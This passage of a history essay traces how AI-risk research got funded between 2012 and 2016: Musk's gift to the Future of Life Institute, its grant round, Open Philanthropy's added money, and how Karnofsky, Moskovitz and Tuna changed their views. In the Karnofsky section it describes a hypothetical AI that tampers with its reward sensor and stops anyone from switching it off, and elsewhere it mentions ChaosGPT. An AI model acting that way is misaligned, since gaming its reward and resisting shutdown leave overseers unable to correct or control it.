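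Fifteen minutes before the conference session at which Musk was due to announce the gift, his assistant called to say he might not go through with it. SpaceX was about to launch a rocket and try to land part of it on a ship, and its staff didn't want other news about Musk to distract from that. Aguirre pointed out that nobody at the conference wanted publicity either. So Musk told the audience he would give a large sum, without saying how much, and Tegmark swore everyone to secrecy until after the launch.

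The researchers' endorsement was probably more than a convenient reason for Musk to give afterwards. He had believed for years that AI could be dangerous, and the signatories could hardly have taught him that, since most of them hadn't said it. In December, he doubted whether research would help. Tegmark predicted in reply that mainstream researchers would take up the subject, and by then he could point to a conference that many of them had agreed to attend. If they had all refused to come, or had come and called the subject nonsense, Musk would presumably have been just as afraid of superintelligence, but he would have had far fewer people to pay. The researchers mattered to him because they could do the work, as well as for their authority.

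The stated reason also suited a wider audience. AI professors were more likely to apply for a grant justified by Hinton and Russell's view that the work was important than by Musk's fear that civilisation would end.

### Choosing the grants

The institute opened applications a week after the announcement. Tegmark and Aguirre could move this quickly because they had spent ten years running similar competitions in physics. They set aside $6 million of Musk's gift for the first round and kept $4 million for whatever looked most promising later. Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total.

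A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 winners, and on 1 July the institute announced awards of about $7 million. Roughly one applicant in eight succeeded. The projects varied a good deal in how closely they depended on the case for AI risk:

| Subject | Led by | Use if superintelligence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people want by watching what they do | Stuart Russell at Berkeley, among others | Better household robots and software assistants |
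| Making AI explain its decisions | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Easier to find mistakes in existing systems |
| Coping with situations the designers never anticipated | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Fewer failures in existing systems |
| Effects of AI on the economy | Michael Webb, Stanford | Advice on jobs and incomes |
| Human control of AI weapons | Heather Roff | Rules for weapons already in development |
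| Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Hard to see one |

The projects on learning what people want come closest to the value alignment problem. A system that worked out people's preferences from their behaviour wouldn't need a programmer to list them all in advance. But people often act against their own wishes, so a system that copied their behaviour might learn their mistakes.

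Most of the grants were small. The largest was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and the other 36 averaged about $150,000. Katja Grace's AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that this and a smaller grant from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

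The largest award, worth £1 million, was for a joint research centre run by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The University of Oxford said the award would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Bostrom promised that the joint centre would "focus explicitly on the long-term impacts of AI", according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. About a fifth of the money from a programme designed to attract mainstream researchers therefore went to two institutes already worried about superintelligence. Tallinn had co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the institute making the grant.

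### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Musk's $6 million would not have paid for all 37 projects. Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start, and Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, had attended the Puerto Rico conference. Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, who had told Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no danger to avert. They concluded that some promising proposals would go unfunded without more money. In May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After its staff attended the panel's final meeting in June, it settled on $1,186,000, which, with Musk's money, was enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest.

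Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) sets out the reasons. One was a technical problem with Musk's gift, which the institute had to spend at an even $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had committed the first $2 million and a quarter of it had gone to one-year projects, $500,000 would have gone unspent in each of the next two years, for a total of $1 million. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction, so it could support the shorter projects. Its staff also encouraged some applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

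Open Philanthropy cared even more about how applicants would see the competition. This was the first programme explicitly meant to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety. If a talented researcher spent weeks on a strong proposal and the panel rejected it for lack of money, that person might never return to the subject. By this reasoning, the extra grant was worth making even if some of the projects could have found money elsewhere, which Open Philanthropy thought fairly likely.

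Open Philanthropy's staff had some criticisms. The institute was asking them for money while also advising them on the quality of the proposals, and they found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had estimated. The organisers had also told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some good applicants from leading universities withdrew between rounds, perhaps because the sums no longer justified the effort. Open Philanthropy thought this might help explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the method based on large neural networks that was already driving much of the progress in AI. In hindsight that was a serious gap, because today's most capable systems are based on deep learning.

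Open Philanthropy also published a long list of personal connections. Dewey helped run the competition and was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to add money. Muehlhauser had moved from running MIRI to a job at GiveWell, and MIRI had submitted two proposals. The outside panel limited the influence of friendship on the awards, but by 2015 many of the funders, organisers and applicants already knew one another.

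### How much did Musk pay?

Nobody seems to have published when Musk's money arrived. The institute's tax filings don't name its donors, but the totals in ProPublica's database put some limits on when the money could have arrived.

| Year | Contributions received | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2.1 million | $1.7 million |
| 2016 | $3.3 million | $2.7 million |
| 2017 | $2.3 million | $2.0 million |
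| 2018 | $2.7 million | $3.0 million |
| 2019 | $2.4 million | $1.3 million |
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |

The steady income is consistent with a gift paid in instalments. If all of Musk's money passed through the institute's accounts, he can't have paid the full $10 million by the end of 2017. The institute had received $7.7 million in total by then, and $1.2 million of that presumably came from Open Philanthropy, which leaves at most $6.5 million from Musk. Total contributions reached $12.8 million by the end of 2019, so he could have finished paying by then.

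Alexander (2022), in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year*, found in the Musk Foundation's tax filing that it gave the institute $4 million in 2021. This is the same sum that the institute had held back in 2015, but Alexander doesn't connect the two, and it may have been a new gift. The panel clearly committed about $6 million of Musk's money to the 2015 winners, but it is uncertain whether or when he paid the other $4 million.

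### Ordinary research under a new name?

Before he gave anything, Musk had raised the most awkward objection to the programme, that people would say they cared about safety and carry on as before. A critic could make a similar objection to the final list of grants. Computer scientists already wanted their programs to be reliable and easy to understand, so perhaps the grants paid them to do ordinary AI research and call it safety.

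The table of projects partly supports this criticism, as does Open Philanthropy's view that other funders might have supported some of the winners. Dietterich thought his own project was new. He said that AI had begun with problems such as chess, where the program has all the relevant information, and had moved on in the 1980s to problems where some information is missing but the program can assign probabilities to the possibilities. He wanted to study how a system should behave when it encounters something its designers never imagined. This research would be useful for self-driving cars, and how a system would behave in such situations is also one of the main worries about superintelligence.

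The organisers replied that they had wanted to attract ordinary AI researchers all along. Tegmark had persuaded Musk with this argument in December. Open Philanthropy added that nobody could yet tell which lines of research would matter once AI became dangerous, so it made sense to bring in people with different backgrounds and see what they tried. On this view, the grants succeeded if the newcomers stayed and recruited their colleagues, even if their first papers had little to do with superintelligence.

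By that standard there was some progress. The Future of Life Institute counted 33 academic papers by its grantees in 2017 alone, when it was still paying most of them the second instalment of their grants. In January 2017, before a second conference, at Asilomar in California, the grantees presented their work with slides full of equations. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that the meetings were now boring, so the organisers had succeeded in creating a field.

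The second conference also produced a much bolder text than the first. The Asilomar AI Principles mention superintelligence, recursive self-improvement and existential risk, and more than 1,200 AI researchers signed them. Tegmark believed the participants in Puerto Rico would not have agreed to such a list. The grants may have contributed to this change, but AI had also advanced. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game that many experts had expected computers to need another decade to master.

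None of this answers Musk's original worry, because a company can publish good safety research and still build dangerous systems as fast as it can. The institute did respond to the narrower complaint about relabelled research by opening a second grant competition in December 2017, limited to the safety of AI that could match or surpass people at every mental task. It said research on nearer-term problems had become more firmly established.

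## What changed Holden Karnofsky's mind between 2012 and 2016?

Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million to Musk's grant programme only three years after Karnofsky called the Singularity Institute's research probably irrelevant. By September 2016 he was describing himself as an advocate of work on AI risk. In his account for Open Philanthropy he gave many reasons for the change, but he thought the most important was that he had misread experts' silence on the subject.

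In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that the more important a subject was, the more likely some group with recognised credentials had studied it. AI researchers seemed to be that group, so he took their silence about the Institute as a sign of strong counterarguments. By early 2015 he thought no such group existed. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that no mainstream field was "the locus of relevant expertise". The risks mix technical and social questions and don't bear on any near-term problem that a branch of computer science would naturally take up.

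Karnofsky wrote this account in hindsight, which can easily make a change of mind look tidier than it was. But readers can check much of it against posts and interview notes that he and his colleagues published in 2014 and 2015.

### Asking the people who ought to know

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They told him that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's questions or avoided them for fear of seeming unserious. He got the impression that these colleagues didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the danger.

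Nobody else can check those conversations, but GiveWell published notes of its interviews after it began a formal investigation in January 2014. Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst, spoke to three senior computer scientists that spring.

Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, thought advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He said that criminals have reasons to write damaging viruses, but researchers have few incentives to build an AI that threatens society. He added that there was little focused discussion of the question and that it would make sense to think about it at least a little.

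Thomas Dietterich, who later won one of the Puerto Rico grants, doubted that an AI would improve itself in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that learning systems run out of memory. He had worked on an automated assistant called CALO, which filled its disks after about a week. But he said that AI researchers might not be the right people to judge safety, just as the developers of jet propulsion might not have known whether it would power record-breaking cars or bombers.

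Stuart Russell was worried about AI risk, and in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he explained why his colleagues were not. He said that they associated the subject with science fiction and took warnings as an attack on their field. He added that thinking about distant risks took time from their own projects and that there was no technical framework for studying them, though none of these is a reason to think AI is safe.

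So the experts had some counterarguments, but not the strong hidden case Karnofsky had imagined in 2012. Mitchell and Dietterich gave brief reasons and then said somebody should look into the matter further. Three interviews are a small sample, though, and Berger drew a more cautious conclusion from them than Karnofsky did.

Their disagreement is visible in GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), which Berger wrote that June. Berger ranked AI third among the possible priorities, behind biosecurity and geoengineering research. He was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, although he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern. Karnofsky added a note saying he found the cause substantially more promising. He wanted to know whether the inactivity came from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or whether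 action might help and nobody was taking it. He guessed the latter.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain the following month, so Karnofsky had begun to abandon his 2012 explanation before anyone knew how researchers would receive the book.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

He nevertheless remembers the reception as the most dramatic piece of evidence. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He says he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it received much favourable attention, and his friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. That report is stronger evidence than the praise, because researchers who had never heard an argument can't already have had a rebuttal to it.

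Russell's agreement impressed Karnofsky too. When Edge hosted an online discussion of the book, Russell accepted that there was a value alignment problem. He had told Berger much the same in February and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, so the book hadn't changed his mind. But now he had said it in public, where other researchers could answer him.

Several of them did answer. Open Philanthropy's staff had been looking for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for, and their 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described the Edge discussion as broadly representative of what they had found. The staff were largely unconvinced. Many critics had attacked the idea of conscious machines driven by negative emotions, whereas Bostrom and Russell were worried about a machine that faithfully pursues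 a badly specified goal.

GiveWell had paused its investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. Karnofsky didn't attend, but Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who advised him, went on GiveWell's behalf. Their reports persuaded him. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* (2015), published that March, called the conference "a major update" and said the open letter showed that a wide variety of experts saw real risks worth studying. Karnofsky later stressed that he had never taken the letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

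The 2015 report treated the signatures as a reason for concern whether or not the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI. If they did, it argued, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without comment a letter that linked to a document discussing it, which implied that the experts weren't paying attention. An inference that reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts are deserves suspicion. This one is partly defensible because researchers could instead have refused to sign, or explained why they thought loss of control was impossible. But a signatory could also have considered the idea, dismissed it, and not minded seeing it in a long list.

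### What a lack of rebuttals can show

Bayes's rule can show how much the reception of a book should have changed Karnofsky's mind. The rule weights each explanation by how strongly it predicted what then happened. The numbers below are invented for illustration, since he gave none.

Take two explanations of why the experts were silent:

- **Hidden counterarguments:** they have a strong case against AI risk and haven't bothered to state it.
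- **Neglect:** hardly any of them have studied the question.

Suppose that in June 2014 he saw a 40 per cent chance that people had strong counterarguments they hadn't stated and a 60 per cent chance that they had neglected the subject, which fits his note. A prominent book gives people with strong counterarguments a good reason to state them, so if they had any, the chance of a friendly reception with no convincing rebuttal might be only 10 per cent. If they had never studied the subject, that chance might be 40 per cent rather than higher, because they could still have ignored the book or laughed at it.

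hidden counterarguments: 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04

neglect: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The sum, 0.28, is the probability he would have given in advance to the reception the book got. He could therefore have thought neglect more likely in June and still have been surprised in the autumn, as he remembers being. The reception lowers the probability of hidden counterarguments to 0.04 ÷ 0.28, or about 14 per cent.

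This calculation is about the experts, but a funder also wants to know whether the case for AI risk is sound. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of being sound if experts have strong counterarguments, and a 30 per cent chance if nobody has examined it.

| | Hidden counterarguments | Neglect | Chance the case is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| June 2014 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| After the book's reception | 14% | 86% | 26% |

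The last column can't rise above 30 per cent, however certain Karnofsky becomes that nobody has looked. A lack of good rebuttals can remove one reason to doubt the argument, but to become more confident than that, he needs evidence about AI itself. Removing that doubt may be enough to justify spending, since a philanthropist can reasonably spend money on a disaster that has a one-in-four chance of being real, but it doesn't show that the argument is right.

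The example also leaves out the possibility that experts are right but can't explain why. Karnofsky used to believe that people who have tried things many times acquire "subtle and hard-to-formalize intuitions". An experienced engineer may sense that a plan won't work but give a poor reason when asked. If AI researchers were like that, he could learn little from their weak rebuttals. He replied that successful researchers are often too busy to think about the long term, and have trained their habits of thought on other problems. This seems right about superintelligence, which nobody has built, but is less convincing about how hard it is to improve AI, which researchers spend their careers finding out.

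Tallinn had drawn a similar conclusion in about 2009 from a few days of asking around the Bay Area. Karnofsky searched for longer and asked more people who were likely to disagree. He had also expected to find a rebuttal, which makes his failure to find one more informative. But he and a few advisers decided which objections were good.

### The objection that researchers didn't make

In 2012, Karnofsky guessed that experts' unstated case against worrying about AI risk resembled his own argument that advanced AI would be developed as a tool rather than an agent. After *Superintelligence* was published, he saw no AI researcher make a similar argument. He concluded that the distinction between tools and agents probably didn't explain the experts' silence and might not matter much.

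Some researchers came closer to it than he acknowledged. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote in December 2014 that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". According to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he compared this fear to worrying that a calculator would start making its own calculations. Dietterich had told Berger that most of the field built specific tools for specific applications. Russell had distinguished agents, which make decisions, from "theorem-provers", which only judge whether statements are true. He thought most of the danger from a theorem-prover would depend on how people used its answers.

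However, Russell made the distinction and was worried anyway. Etzioni denied that a machine would develop its own purposes, which doesn't address Bostrom's fear about the purposes people give it. Neither Russell nor Etzioni made Karnofsky's full argument that developers would choose to build planning tools and that this would make research on agents useless. So Karnofsky's observation is true of his full argument but not of the general idea. His colleagues didn't drop the idea, and the 2015 report still listed it among the uncertainties.

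He had a better reason for losing confidence in tools. In March and April 2015 he had long conversations about machine learning with Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, another young researcher (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, 2015). Researchers were especially excited about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. DeepMind had trained a program to play Atari games this way, with the score as the reward.

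Reinforcement learning produces a system that acts, and getting it to clearly report the alternatives and their likely consequences would take extra work. Deep learning makes that harder because the program's knowledge is spread over a large network that people can't easily read. These methods changed Karnofsky's mind about two possibilities he had considered unlikely: that agents would be easier to build than tools, and that people would be unable to check a tool's reasoning.

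Karnofsky later gave an example of what could go wrong, which depends less on anyone's reputation than his other reasons do. A program that can act outside a video game might learn to maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that measures that reward, then preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. This would formally solve the problem its makers set. The program might not find this solution until it was quite sophisticated, so it could pass every test beforehand.

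### Trusting speculation, and the people who speculate

Karnofsky also came to think better of the effective altruists, the community trying to work out how to do the most good. By then it included many of the people who had told him about AI in 2007. He had believed that many of them relied on Pascal's mugging. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) records a discussion he had with MIRI's leaders that January. Conversations like this helped convince him that the key staff expected to defend probabilities of at least 1 or 10 per cent. He was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, who seemed to read research as critically as GiveWell did. MIRI had also become better run.

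Some of this reasoning is circular. Karnofsky trusted the community more because it had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously because he trusted the community. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. But he also had some separate evidence for trusting the community. When Open Philanthropy compared causes by its own criteria, it favoured most of those that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics.

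Karnofsky had also become less distrustful of plans that nobody could test and adjust. He studied the history of philanthropy and found that more successes than he expected had stayed close to someone's original vision. He also read about Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who reasoned from simple principles to conclusions that shocked his contemporaries, such as equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts. Karnofsky looked for cases where such reasoning had led Bentham badly astray and found no obvious ones.

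Karnofsky knew that history remembers the visionaries who turned out to be right, but he argued that this didn't fully explain their apparent success. The objection is still serious, because he could look up Bentham but not the hundreds of forgotten pamphleteers who argued just as logically and were wrong. He concluded only that a simple argument with strange implications deserves attention until someone finds the flaw, and he still thought it unwise to bet on an idea just because it seemed logical.

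### Too late to be useful?

In early 2015, as Karnofsky accepted the case, he began to worry that he was too late. Open Philanthropy looked for problems that were important, tractable and neglected, meaning they received little money or attention. AI risk might no longer be neglected because of Bostrom's readers, the open letter and above all Musk's $10 million. He noted that whatever had convinced him could have convinced other donors at the same time.

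By the time enough respected people have endorsed a cause to convince a sceptical funder, they have probably convinced other donors too. This made Karnofsky's two tests, endorsement and neglectedness, hard to pass together. AI risk could pass both only if it became respectable before it attracted much funding.

MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Musk's gift, spread over three years, came to about $3.3 million a year, which more than doubled the money in a very small field. By comparison, GiveWell estimated in 2014 that American philanthropists were spending tens of millions a year on nuclear security and hundreds of millions on climate change. In March 2015, GiveWell's staff were unsure what Musk's gift would leave for others to fund, so they made AI one of several second-rank priorities, behind hiring someone for biosecurity.

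Karnofsky and his colleagues learned from the grant competition that good proposals could still go unfunded. He then hired Daniel Dewey, one of its organisers, to survey the whole field. By May 2016 Musk was putting his time and much of his money into OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on that scale, and he now called the cause highly neglected.

### The decision of 2016

Karnofsky had also come to think that powerful AI might arrive sooner. In May 2016, his *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more.

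Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts, although the one he found most useful was consistent with his own estimate. Half of its respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of AI able to do most human jobs by 2024 or earlier, but he suspected that they had answered without much thought. He relied mainly on Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who were listing the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't reproduce. The list wasn't obviously long, and nothing on it clearly required decades of work. He said a longer list or lower estimates from his advisers could have reduced his estimate, and that this distinguished it from the made-up probabilities in Pascal's mugging. For comparison, he gave a chance of 5 per cent or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat by the same date as his AI estimate.

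In 2012 Karnofsky had counted MIRI's lack of senior endorsements against it, but by 2016 he was relying on three early-career researchers who were close friends of his. He was open about this, and said that outsiders could probably reach his view only by forming "high-trust relationships with technical advisors" of their own. He had good reasons to prefer long discussions with well-informed people to quick answers from famous ones, but a reader who didn't know the three researchers had little more evidence than Karnofsky had been given in 2007.

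Karnofsky announced the decision that spring in his post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the Singularity Institute's five claims, he had changed his mind most about the claim that work done now could help. He used to think that AI methods would change so much that early research would be useless. A 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years weakened that objection, and he had since learned of specific problems that researchers could start on, such as AI systems tampering with their rewards. He still didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, and he was separately concerned about deliberate misuse of AI. He also wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the technical work, which few of them were yet doing.

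Before publishing, his team asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find critics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, as the neglect explanation predicts. But a few prominent people whom Karnofsky suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and they were among the most likely to have a good rebuttal. He listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

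The decision committed his senior staff's time more than money. Karnofsky said AI would get more of that time in 2016 than any other cause, but warned that large grants might be a long way off. He promised to review the arrangement in about a year.

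## Were Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna persuaded, or did they delegate?

Karnofsky could commit his staff's time to AI risk, but the money belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna. They had met him more than five years earlier, when they had promised to give away a fortune and didn't know where to start.

In 2010, Moskovitz and Tuna, both in their mid-twenties, became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, a campaign by Bill Gates and Warren Buffett to get billionaires to donate most of their wealth. Moskovitz was busy with Asana, the software company he had co-founded after leaving Facebook, so Tuna took on the work of finding causes. She left her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2011 and approached philanthropy like a reporting assignment, interviewing hundreds of people.

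Most of them advised her to start from her passions or from problems that had touched her own life. Some pointed to Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who carries a gene that raises his risk of Parkinson's disease and had given $150 million for work on it (Cha, *Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz*, Washington Post, 2014). Tuna thought donors who chose this way passed up many chances to do good. She still thought so in 2025, when she said that if every major donor followed their passions, the most disadvantaged people would lose out (*Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025).

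Tuna came across GiveWell in late 2010, in a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, and met Karnofsky through a mutual friend at around the same time. *Our Story*, by Moskovitz and Tuna, calls an early conversation with him a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that adding iodine to salt easily prevents it. Few donors are drawn to a cause like salt iodization, and the couple wondered how many similar problems they had never heard of. Tuna joined GiveWell's board in April 2011. That December, as *Guest post from Cari Tuna* announced, Good Ventures gave $750,000 to GiveWell's two top-rated charities, which worked on malaria and parasitic worms.

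Karnofsky was arguing against the Singularity Institute when the couple chose him, so they can't have chosen him for believing that AI risk was worth funding. Tuna commented on a draft of his 2012 critique. She had therefore encountered the case for AI risk, and many objections to it, three years before she and Moskovitz funded any work on the problem.

### Who decided what

A month after the critique, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* how the two organisations would "act as a single team". They would keep one list of priorities, divide the research between them and put every funding request through the same process. Each kept full authority over its own money and would make its own decision if they couldn't agree, though this had not yet happened.

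At this stage Tuna was doing much of the work herself. In 2011 she had started a list of possible causes, which grew to hundreds of entries, from malaria to marijuana policy. By late 2014 she was one of four full-time researchers investigating them. The team dropped asteroids, an early candidate, after learning that NASA already tracked the big ones and that the chance of an impact large enough to cause extinction was about one in 100 million. AI was on the same list, and Tuna told Cha that she wanted the list to include anything that could seriously derail humanity's progress.

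The donors had delegated to Karnofsky, and he in turn delegated to programme officers. Once Open Philanthropy had settled on a cause, it usually looked for a programme officer to choose the grants. In *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015), Karnofsky said that nobody could understand the criminal justice grants without knowing why he and his colleagues had trusted Chloe Cockburn, out of everyone in the world, as "our agent" in that field.

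The donors kept the power to refuse grants. In the earliest days, staff got approval for a grant by emailing Tuna. But Good Ventures had no staff of its own, so if she doubted a recommendation, she had no team to check it. She told Cha that Moskovitz had more appetite for risk than she did and that she had to work against her own reluctance.

They also took part in the largest decisions about money. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Moskovitz wrote that "the 4 of us", including Tuna, had always made one decision together. He seems to have meant how much to spend on existential risk, and the other two were presumably Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who later succeeded Karnofsky. Moskovitz also had a vote on Open Philanthropy's board, but not a controlling one. He wrote elsewhere on the forum that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders. That still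 gave him a great deal of power, since Open Philanthropy had to care what its only large client thought.

Neither donor seems to have published their reasons for approving the first AI grant in 2015, so the main evidence of whether they believed in it is what they said about a decade later.

### Moskovitz and the off switch

Moskovitz gave his fullest account in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025. He said he was investing in an AI company called Vicarious when he and Tuna were starting to give money "near" the effective altruists, many of whom cared a great deal about AI risk. At first he dismissed their fears as "sci-fi". He assumed that developers would build advanced AI on a computer with no network connection and turn it off if there was a problem, and that nobody would give it a dangerous goal.

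Moskovitz dated his AI investing to 2012, but he had backed Vicarious when it launched in February 2011, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in the Less Wrong post *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*. The company wanted to build software that learned the way the human brain does. In August 2012 the couple's investment firm, which had promised its profits to their foundation, led a $15 million funding round, and Moskovitz joined the board. Vicarious (2012) quoted him in its press release as saying the technology could improve all lives and revolutionise every industry.

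So Moskovitz took the prospect of powerful AI seriously but dismissed the danger. Musk also invested in Vicarious, and said in 2014 that he did it to keep an eye on AI. Moskovitz gave no such motive in the press release or the interview.

Tuna's quote in the press release is harder to interpret. "It's essential that the right people bring this technology into the world," she said, which implies that the wrong people might do harm with it. This is the earliest hint of concern from either donor. But investors often say similar things about founders they back, and worrying that the wrong people will own AI is different from worrying that nobody will be able to control it.

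Moskovitz attributed his change of mind to what he had seen companies do with AI, rather than to the Singularity Institute's long-standing warning that an AI might behave well until nobody could switch it off. His old plan for isolating AI now struck him as "so dumb", because the first thing developers do, he said, is connect it to the internet. The most impressive demonstrations often had the fewest limits on what the system could reach, since leaving out permission controls is the easiest way to build a demo. People also gave AI dangerous goals. One person wrote ChaosGPT, a program that instructed a language model to destroy the world.

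He blamed much of this on "Moloch", a nickname for competition that drives everyone towards a result none of them wants. Tallinn had made a similar point to Karnofsky in 2011, and Moskovitz seems to have accepted it after seeing such competition happen.

What he saw is good evidence that people will be careless with AI, but weaker evidence that their carelessness will be catastrophic. ChaosGPT destroyed nothing, and an AI connected to the internet threatens humanity only if it is both very capable and either inclined or instructed to do harm.

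Moskovitz had also doubted that AI would become so capable. Even around the time of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, he thought that such systems couldn't do maths and would never scale. He remembers calling them "stochastic parrots", but that phrase comes from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, so he may have been using a later term to describe his earlier doubts. He said he later reviewed statements like these that he had made and found that he had been "totally wrong".

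Checking old predictions is a sounder way to change one's mind than most, since a person who does it can't easily pretend to have known all along. Tallinn looked for errors in Yudkowsky's argument in 2009, before he could test it against events, while Moskovitz waited until he could see some of the results. His account would be easier to judge if he had published the predictions with their dates, but his remarks about them at least don't flatter him.

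### The money moved first

On his account, the couple were paying for work on AI risk years before he was fully convinced that it was needed.

| Date | What the couple did with their money | What one of them thought | When they said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 and 2012 | Invested in Vicarious | Moskovitz: AI risk was "sci-fi" | 2025 |
| 2015 | Paid for their first AI risk grant | Tuna: glad that somebody was working on it, but felt little urgency | 2026 |
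| About 2019 | Continued to fund AI risk | Moskovitz: language models would never scale | 2025 |
| After November 2022 | Expected to spend more on existential risk | Moskovitz: they were spending too little | At the time |

Moskovitz's doubts about language models in 2019 (third row) don't show that he was still dismissing the risk from AI, because a person can think that AI will one day be dangerous and also think that language models are a dead end. He hasn't said when he stopped thinking of the risk as science fiction. It could have been before the 2015 grant or well after it.

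The last row comes from a comment Moskovitz wrote after the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of work on existential risk, closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. He wrote that he had moved towards expecting advanced AI sooner over "the past ~5 years", which would put the start of the change in about 2017 or 2018. He thought the couple were underfunding existential risk even if one ignored future generations. The comment fits the later interview fairly well, and he wrote it without being asked to explain his change of mind.

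His doubts also didn't stop the grants from growing. Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, two years before GPT-2, so Moskovitz was funding the lab while he had little faith in the kind of system that later made it famous.

### Tuna's slower change

In a 2026 interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said that her heart had been in global health for most of her time in philanthropy. She was always glad that colleagues were working on AI safety, but she "didn't fully feel the urgency the way they did". She said that when the funding began in 2015, the field was small and it seemed it would be a long time before any of it mattered.

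Tuna said no single argument had changed her mind. She watched AI improve year after year, and she trusted the colleagues closest to it. Unlike Moskovitz, who describes being proved wrong by events, she acknowledges that part of her concern still rests on other people's judgement.

Tuna's statements at the time don't contradict this. In 2014 she called the list of possible catastrophes "pretty scary" and told Cha that she wanted to consider future people as well as those alive now, but she was talking about the whole list, including asteroids. When O'Neil interviewed her in late 2015, Open Philanthropy was already funding work on AI. Tuna said that there was no objectively best cause and that she and her colleagues were making the best bets they could, which is compatible with being unsure about any particular grant.

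Tuna's version calls for a little wariness because it makes a good advertisement for Coefficient Giving. By 2026 the organization was recruiting other wealthy donors and offering to tell them where their money would do the most good, and in her story the founders trusted their experts about AI, who turned out to be early and right. Still, her account is more believable because it is slightly awkward for a philanthropist to admit that she paid for years of work on a danger she didn't feel, and because Moskovitz separately gave a similar account.

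The first grant, to the Future of Life Institute, also didn't require much conviction. It was about one part in 7,000 of a fortune that Forbes had put at $8.1 billion. Even if the couple thought AI risk had only a modest chance of being real, they could reasonably have spent that much to learn more about it.

### What they were trusting

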